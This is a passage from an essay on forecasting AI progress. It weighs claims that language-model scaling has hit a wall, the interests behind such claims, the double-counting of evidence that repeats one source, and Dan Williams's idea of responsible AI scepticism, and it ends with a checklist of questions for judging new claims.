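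The panel's specific criticisms are more useful for forecasting than the 76 percent figure because researchers can test them again with each new model. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the criticisms include weak long-term planning, no continual learning and no structured memory of events. Agents have since completed much longer tasks, which weakens the criticism about planning, but they still can't learn a job over months as a person does.

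### Interests and echoes

AI companies need investors to believe that progress will continue. Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) argues that even warnings of disaster help them raise money, because a company that claims to be close to a dangerous breakthrough can attract investment before it makes a profit. Salon's example is Altman, who warned electricity companies about an AI attack on the grid while trying to sell them OpenAI's products. AAAI describes a similar suspicion among researchers, but asks whether companies really benefit from saying that their product could end humanity. The theory also doesn't easily explain warnings from people who leave. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he thought AI development was out of control, and his warning was very unlikely to be meant to raise money for the company.

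The doubters have interests too. Sutskever's company had far less money than its rivals, as Obsolete points out, so he stood to gain if investors stopped believing that the largest computing cluster would win. LeCun's company is building an alternative to language models. Marcus wrote in 2022 that he had spent his career lobbying for hybrid systems, and he has founded two AI companies. Well-known critics also gain readers when a model fails.

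People with an interest in a claim are more likely to make it whether or not it is true, which moves the likelihood ratio towards 1. In the table above, a company head's denial lowers the probability of a wall only from 15 to 13 percent, because nearly every company head would deny it. The employees' account of Orion deserved more weight, because people who own shares in a company have little reason to spread bad news about its next model. However, The Information's readers could not know whether some of the sources had other motives.

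Repetition can mislead a forecaster more than any single biased source. Suppose ten articles say that language models have hit a wall, and each seems to have a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A forecaster who treats them as independent applies that ratio ten times and raises the probability of a wall from 15 to 91 percent. If all ten retell the same report, the probability should rise only to about 21 percent.

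Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall* shows how hard it can be to count independent sources of doubt. It reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may all be facing diminishing returns, citing articles by The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters. The three outlets did their own reporting, but their unnamed sources may have overlapped. Tech Brew adds one new piece of evidence, an interview with Sophie Lebrecht of the Allen Institute for AI. She saw performance levelling off in pretraining but plenty of room for improvement in later training, which described the next two years well.

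Later evidence that seemed to support the same reports was partly a result of them. Marcus counted Satya Nadella's remarks about scaling laws among the signs that scaling was failing. But Nadella was commenting on the debate of the previous weeks, so his remarks were mostly a result of the reports and added little evidence. The following spring, a Slashdot post shared an article about the AAAI survey. The article quoted a remark in New Scientist by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped to organise the AAAI report, that the benefits of scaling "in the conventional sense" had visibly plateaued about a year earlier. It then cited the November news about OpenAI. A reader could easily have taken the survey, Russell's remark and the November reports for three separate discoveries, although some of the survey's respondents had probably read the same news.

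### Responsible scepticism

In November 2026, Dan Williams proposed a more careful kind of doubt, which he calls "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic opposes three predictions: that AI will do most of the work of improving AI within a few years, that this will quickly lead to systems far beyond any human at nearly every mental task, and that such systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Williams notes that each prediction combines a direction of change with its speed and scale, and the responsible sceptic disputes the speed and scale.

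Williams doesn't count people as responsible sceptics if they call language models fancy autocomplete, deny abilities that the models have or will clearly have soon, or confidently predict that deep learning is about to hit a wall. A responsible sceptic also doesn't assume that the human mind depends on something no machine could copy. Williams admits that none of the arguments for his position is decisive, and he concludes that societies have to plan for the possibility that it is wrong.

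He argues that very dramatic changes are rare, so a forecaster should start with a low probability for them. But measured trends also tend to continue for a while, and here the two rules of thumb conflict. If the time horizon keeps doubling at its recent pace, it will exceed a human working life around the end of 2030. For nothing dramatic to happen, either the trend has to break or its effects outside the tests have to be small, and a sceptic should say which. A low starting probability can also rise quickly. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises a probability of 1 percent to 17 percent. His argument is most convincing for the third prediction, because electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live.

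*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, argues against Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict limits hold back its progress. Williams counts Narayanan among the responsible sceptics. METR's finding that AI probably speeds up research at Anthropic is evidence against such strict limits. Evidence from ordinary programming supports the sceptics, since AI has multiplied the amount of code written but increased the number of finished releases much less.

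In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Eryk Salvaggio (2025) objects from the other side. He calls the evidence for a path to AGI "flimsy", says it rests partly on faith in scaling laws, and wants policy to concentrate on the most likely harms. He also complains that people treat all AI as if it were language models. He wrote before the 2026 results, which make it much harder to deny that general-purpose models are gaining abilities. But he can still argue that nobody has defined AGI well enough to say how close it is, and that biased automated decisions are already harming people.

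In practice, accepting the direction of AI progress commits a sceptic to very little. Years after his deadline had passed, Hinton could still say that he had been right about the direction of radiology. A sceptic can also keep to Williams's rules by accepting each new ability only once a model has shown it. Williams counts Pinker among the responsible sceptics, although Alexander traces Pinker's doubts about further improvement back to 2019. Responsible sceptics would be easier to judge if they said how slowly they expect AI to progress, for example by predicting that the 50 percent time horizon will not pass 500 hours before 2029.

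Williams's doubt would mainly lower the probability of acceleration in the forecast for 2027, which affects the average time horizon far more than the probability of a slowdown does. Good arguments against a very fast takeoff therefore deserve more attention from forecasters than another claim that progress has stopped.

### Questions for the next claim

These questions apply equally to a claimed wall and a claimed breakthrough.

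- Which method, measure and budget does the claim concern? The reports about Orion were good evidence about larger pretraining and poor evidence about reasoning models.
- What result, by what date, would prove it wrong? If the speaker can't name one, the claim can't be scored.
- How likely was this news if the claim is false? Companies announce impressive results, and newspapers report disappointment, in good years and bad.
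- Who tested what? A failure means little if the tester used an old or free model once. A success means less if the model had practised on the test, had many attempts, or relied on software that its rivals did not have.
- Has anyone without a stake in the result repeated it?
- Where did the evidence first appear? Ten articles with one source between them should count once.
- Does the speaker gain by being believed? An admission that costs the speaker something deserves more weight.
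- What did the same person predict two or three years ago, in the original words and not in a later summary?
- Is the disagreement about whether something will happen, or about when?
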